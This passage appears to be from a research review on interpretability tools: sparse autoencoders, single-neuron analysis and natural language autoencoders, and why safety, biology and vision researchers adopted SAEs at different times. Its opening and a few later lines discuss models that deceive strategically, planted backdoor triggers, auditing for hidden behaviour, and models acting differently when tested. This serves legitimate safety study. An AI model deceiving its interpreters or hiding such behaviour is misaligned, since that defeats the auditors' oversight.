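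The blog Astral Codex Ten raises the further worry that the interpreter in such tools is usually a copy of the model it is supposed to expose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that an NLA would be honest even about a dishonest model, because its training rewards complete descriptions, but they have not shown this for a model that deceives strategically. They also point out that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in it). An SAE or a probe might still detect such information.

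### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, the original reason for training SAEs instead of reading single neurons. He had helped produce some of that evidence.

His first example is InceptionV1, an image classifier from the early years of interpretability research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it using later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but they didn't combine unrelated concepts, which superposition would predict they'd do.

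The second example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He attributes many of the apparent mixtures of jobs to how neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give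 weak activity.

His colleagues tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those subnetworks raised prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than any other.

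AI agents then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. This test is easy, because even a description that is far too broad will rarely fit a random passage. In a harder test, replacing the neuron's activity with activity predicted from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

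### Replies to Goodfire

The results may, however, depend on the texts Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argued that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, since those are the ones that worry safety researchers. It proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons that look tidy on ordinary web text might not be tidy on these inputs.

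Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), questions the sparsity result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active subnetwork untouched. If it is counted, their test kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Even with sparse activity, a large model therefore uses too many neurons to produce an answer for a person to read them one by one.

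Giving every neuron one clear function wouldn't fully eliminate superposition either. Goodfire's neurons are hidden units in the small networks inside each layer. Each one adds a fixed direction to the vector that passes from layer to layer, the same vector that Anthropic's auditing SAEs read. A model has far more neurons than that vector has entries, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and the combined vector would still be hard to read entry by entry.

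### Neurons against SAE features

The most direct comparison comes from Arora and Wu, who also worked on AxBench, and their colleagues. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that tracing how a model computes an answer takes about as few hidden neurons from its MLP layers as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP layers' outputs, which mix the contributions of different neurons. The finding removes one reason to train an SAE, but a short list of neurons is useful only if a person can understand each one.

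*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, examines that problem. It describes a neuron that adds "John" both in text about the hacking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron's automated description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name. A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may therefore do the same thing in all of them. In the cases the researchers sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

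*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original's helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons also avoid the instability of SAEs, because two teams studying the same model will always find the same neurons. Nobody has yet reported a blind audit in which some teams use neurons and others use SAE features.

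### Models without words

NLAs are of little use to most biologists and many vision researchers, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so that model must be able to write. ESM-2 produces amino acids and DINOv2 produces vectors. A biologist could connect a separate language model to ESM-2, but the warm start would need English descriptions of what ESM-2's activations contain. Swiss-Prot could supply these for known proteins, but training on them would mostly teach the tool to repeat what biologists have already recorded. An activation oracle would have the same problem, because it would also need correct answers to learn from.

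False claims would also be harder to check in biology, where ruling out an invented binding site might take a laboratory experiment. Someone auditing a chatbot can check many of an NLA's statements against the transcript. An NLA would suit a chatbot that accepts pictures, such as LLaVA, since it contains a language model, but the descriptions would cover how the chatbot interprets an image, not how the image encoder represents it.

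Neurons are a more realistic alternative in these fields, because protein models and image encoders have them too. Vision researchers can judge a neuron by looking at the images that activate it, as Cammarata did. But his cleanest result required retraining the network with a better design, which doesn't help a hospital that has to explain a model it already uses.

Biologists still need to compare SAE features with a model's hidden units, which are what Goodfire studies. InterPLM's features matched far more Swiss-Prot concepts than "neurons" did, but those neurons were the 320 entries of each layer's activation, not the hidden units. Running the same test on ESM-2's hidden units would show whether a biologist needs to train an SAE.

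## Why the fields moved at different times

Interest in SAEs on LessWrong, the online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work, peaked in the summer of 2024. LessWrong's list of posts that users tagged *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* has 39 from July to September of that year. The number fell to 24 in the next quarter, 18 in the first quarter of 2025, and 6 by that summer. Google DeepMind's announcement came five days before the end of the first quarter of 2025, when the decline was well under way, so it can't have started it. The 2024 peak also matches agarriga's recollection that researchers were most excited that year.

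### How large the mismatch was

The list has 19 posts from 2023, 105 from 2024, 42 from 2025 and 10 from January to late April 2026. Some of the drop after 2024 may come from changes in how people tag their posts, and safety researchers may have moved their SAE work from the forum to conferences.

No count seems to cover safety, biology and vision together. The closest is in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October 2026 survey, which sorts 138 studies by main topic. One dates from 2023, and the rest divide as follows:

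| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing SAEs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All other topics | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The researchers chose these studies from 194 candidates and caution against reading the figures as a growth curve. They dated each study by the version they cited, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts as 2025. They also left out biology and most of computer vision. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that safety researchers stopped using SAEs.

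Conference figures cover more fields but are less specific. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" accepted at five large AI conferences rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The keyword covers much more than SAEs. The count would have risen even if interest had stayed the same, because the conferences are growing. ICLR, one of the five, accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 in 2025 (ICLR, 2026). But the total number of accepted papers across the five rose by only 38 per cent in 2025, so the topic's share grew too.

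*Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere*, a set of unsigned notes from April 2026, counts at least 10 SAE papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at least 5 at ICLR 2026. The NeurIPS count is about one paper in 500, which doesn't support the notes' title. The ICLR count is too low, since the October survey cites at least eight ICLR 2026 papers with SAEs in their titles.

Journal databases miss even more. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" found only 23 publications from 2024, fewer than the number of SAE posts on LessWrong that summer. A keyword search can also miss a biology paper that uses an SAE as one step among many. Sorting papers by field is unreliable too. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* is a vision paper, but its abstract introduces SAEs by describing their value for AI safety.

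The number of posts about SAEs fell sharply on the main safety forum while published work on them grew elsewhere, including work on safety. These counts can't show whether SAEs were useful, because people also adopt a method when it is fashionable or easy to run.

### Different tasks

Google DeepMind's team wanted a better detector of harmful intent, while many biologists wanted to see what a protein model had learned. If this difference in tasks caused the split, SAEs should do well and badly at the same kinds of task in every field, and they largely do. Linear probes beat SAE features at finding labelled attributes in photographs of birds, and Goodfire returned to raw activations to predict the effects of genetic variants. Meanwhile, researchers supervised by Smith and Nanda posted work on exploring data with SAEs in August 2025, less than five months after the announcement.

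Some adopters say they want SAEs to find patterns that nobody has specified. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for this purpose, pointing to the hundreds of petabytes of data in scientific archives.

Other researchers chose their targets beforehand. *GOLF* predicts which variants of the protein myocilin cause disease, and *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* tries to separate real large-scale changes in DNA from false alarms. SAEs usually have no advantage when the target is known, but both teams also wanted to interpret the features. The *GOLF* team fitted a regression from SAE features to an existing score for each mutation, to learn which features were associated with disease. A linear probe on raw activations might have predicted the scores just as well,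 but its weights would have been hard to interpret.

### Weaker rivals outside text

Protein models and many image encoders can't follow a prompt, so SAEs have less competition there. If that explains the split, SAE work should have grown outside text and shrunk within it. The number of speech and multimodal studies in the survey did rise from 1 to 11, but the number of other studies, which are mostly about text, also rose slightly, from 52 to 55. The count for 2026 stops in October.

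Researchers kept publishing SAE work on text even though competing methods are strong there. The survey cites CLaS-Bench, which tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. A difference-in-means steering vector scored 84.5, while one made from SAE features scored 42.3. The two worked best at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

The lack of prompting in vision and biology helps to explain why groups in those fields found SAEs attractive, but it doesn't explain why many of them never tried linear probes, which work in every field. In the prophage test by Lindsey and colleagues, a classifier on raw activations beat the SAE feature.

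### News and publication lag

Biologists may simply have heard the bad news later, or published old work after it arrived. The dates support this for some papers:

| Date | Doubts about SAEs | Work in biology and vision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A LessWrong post reports that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in a model of the game Othello | – |
| April 2024 | – | A LessWrong post applies SAEs to image models |
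| October and November 2024 | SAEs do poorly at removing dangerous knowledge, and a LessWrong post asks what SAE probing is good for | *InterPLM* appears as a preprint |
| February 2025 | – | Evo 2, the archetypal SAE and the first paper by Stevens's team appear |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind announces its change of priorities | – |
| Summer 2025 | ICML publishes *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | ICML publishes Adams's protein paper, and the journal *PNAS* publishes Gujral's |

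Several of the best-known biology and vision papers came out before the announcement. The groups behind them took up SAEs while safety researchers were still enthusiastic or just beginning to doubt them. Some papers from the summer of 2025 look like late adoption only because journals and conferences take months to publish.

Lag can't explain projects that appeared much later. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained SAEs on an RNA language model. They first posted the paper in October 2025, seven months after the announcement, and revised it in May 2026. By then the doubts were easy to find. Nanda had assessed the evidence at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and ICML had published the main negative study in the same proceedings as Adams's paper.

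Citations give mixed evidence of whether adopters noticed the negative results. The main text of the RNA paper cites early successes with language models and proteins but none of the negative results. It also credits Neuronpedia to Anthropic, which didn't build it, so the researchers probably weren't following the safety field closely. The main text of *PairSAE*, which Migliorini and colleagues posted in June 2026, doesn't cite the negative results either.

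Two other papers reflect more awareness of this research. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* cites the study of feature absorption. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (November 2026) cites both the 113-dataset study and SAEBench. These four examples are not a survey, but they show that some people outside safety had heard of the research.

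By late 2026, a biologist could also learn about SAEs entirely from other biologists. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites *InterPLM*, the papers by Adams's and Gujral's teams, and earlier work that applied SAEs to single cells.

A biologist using SAEs to look for an unknown protein motif could accept every negative result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and continue the search. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* concluded that "we cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks" and asked for stronger baselines.

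### The cost of slow research

A safety team that expects very powerful AI within a few years loses more from a slow research programme than a biologist does. If this caused the split, such teams should have dropped SAEs first and moved to quicker methods. Google DeepMind's team did so, and gave its short time horizon as a reason. New subjects were also competing with SAEs for the team's time. In his talk on the change, Nanda said that research on how models behave when they know they are being tested had become possible only very recently, because it needs more capable models.

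Anthropic is the main counterexample. Its leaders also expect very powerful AI soon, yet it used SAEs in its audits in early 2026. Concern about delay therefore explains Google DeepMind's decision better than it explains safety researchers' behaviour in general.

Safety teams also have to keep up with new models, and Anthropic trained a separate SAE for each of the two it audited in early 2026. Biologists can use the same model for years. Meta's researchers published ESM-2 in 2023, and *GOLF* still built on it, while *PairSAE* used it as a point of comparison. Many projects can share an SAE trained on a model like that, which spreads out the work of training it. The October survey lists a reusable set of features among the better reasons to choose an SAE.

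### Free SAEs and software

Free tools made it easy to start using SAEs. McDougall and colleagues show how to load a Gemma Scope 2 SAE in a few lines of code with the free library SAELens, and recommend settings for people who don't know which to pick. But Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025, and both Gemma Scope releases cover only language models, so neither could have given biologists ready-made SAEs for their own models.

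Biologists could reuse a few SAEs already trained on biological models. The *GOLF* team used an existing one for ESM-2, and the prophage study used the one released with Evo 2. Other researchers borrowed the design and trained their own SAEs. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an SAE with the same design and number of features as *InterPLM*'s, but trained on 100,000 sequences instead of five million proteins. (Nanobodies are small antibody fragments.) The structural-variant team tried 31 combinations of size and sparsity on Evo 2 before choosing one. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of two gene-activity models without outside funding, then published them with browsable catalogues of their features.

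In these cases, cheap training and a published recipe mattered at least as much as free weights. But safety researchers had the same advantages. The first Gemma Scope came out in July 2024, at the start of LessWrong's busiest quarter for SAEs, and the number of posts fell after that quarter even though the SAEs remained free. Low cost can explain why many people tried the method, but not why safety researchers lost interest while other fields kept using it.

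### Did adopters ask for less evidence?

Adopters might also have kept using SAEs because they never ran the comparisons that disappointed safety researchers. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues complained in 2026 that existing evaluations in vision mostly relied on indirect scores or on looking at examples.

The RNA paper illustrates the problem. GPT-5 labelled one feature "stem helix" because about 55 per cent of its activity fell in stems, the paired sections of a folded RNA molecule. That figure means little unless we know what share of the sampled RNA is in stems, which the table of labels doesn't give. The main analyses also include no linear probe or random control. But Kim and Nam called their work exploratory, not a validated method of discovery.

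Other papers set a higher standard. These are the main comparisons in ten of the biology and vision papers discussed so far:

| Paper | Subject | What the researchers compared the SAE with |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Proteins | Linear probes on the same model's raw activations |
| Tsui and colleagues | Protein engineering | Linear probes on the same model's raw activations |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prophages | A classifier on the same model's raw activations, and conventional software |
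| Klotz and colleagues | Images | Linear probes, an untrained SAE and random activity |
| Cywiński and Deja | Image generators | Nine rival methods for removing concepts |
| Hu and colleagues | Enzymes | Conventional sequence searches, but not raw activations |
| Simon and Zou | Proteins | Single neurons, and an SAE trained on a model with shuffled weights |
| Pach and colleagues | Images | Single neurons |
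| Migliorini and colleagues | Protein structure | Neurons from a different model |
| Kim and Nam | RNA | No rival method |

Four of the ten papers compared SAEs with a classifier or probe on the same model's raw activations, and two more compared them with established tools from their own field. The other four had weaker comparisons or none. The ten papers are not a random sample, so these proportions can't be generalized to biology or vision as a whole. It would be unfair to fault the 2025 papers for not using the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which came out in February 2026, though shuffling a model's weights was already a known control.

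Weak evidence made it easier to be optimistic, but two facts suggest it wasn't the main cause. Adams's team still valued its SAE for the readable features after ordinary probes had mostly matched it. And by Google DeepMind's own account, its team had been no stricter about evidence at the same stage. The fields may have moved at different times partly because language model researchers started about a year earlier and had more time to become disappointed.

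### SAE research and SAE use

Several of these causes probably worked together. Biologists and vision researchers often wanted readable features more than accurate detectors, they couldn't get such features by prompting, and training an SAE took few resources. Publication lag explains some of the papers from 2025 but hardly any from late 2026. Differences in standards of evidence and in the consequences of delay also contributed, though each has clear exceptions.

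Much of the mismatch comes from comparing research on SAEs with applications of them. Google DeepMind cut back on research into how SAEs work and how to improve them, while most of the biology papers apply a known design to a new model. *PairSAE* and *ProtSAE* are exceptions, and vision researchers did more to develop the method, as with the archetypal SAE. Many of the LessWrong posts from 2024 propose new designs, training tricks or scores, so part of the decline on that forum reflects less research on the method.

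The fields look much closer together when only studies that apply SAEs are compared. In the October survey, studies of safety and alignment rose from 2 to 6 to 9 over the three years. Studies mainly about designing SAEs or methods for studying their features fell from half of the total in 2024 to 39 per cent in 2026. Like biologists, safety researchers were therefore moving from perfecting SAEs towards applying them.

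Two differences between the fields remain. Only safety researchers lost hope of getting a complete list of what a model represents, because few biologists had needed one. The second difference appeared in mid-2026, when Anthropic's published audits came to rely on probes and natural language autoencoders. This is better evidence than anything in Google DeepMind's announcement that a safety team was using SAEs less. But in the same month, Anthropic published new research on SAEs from its fellowship programme that described them as a valuable tool.
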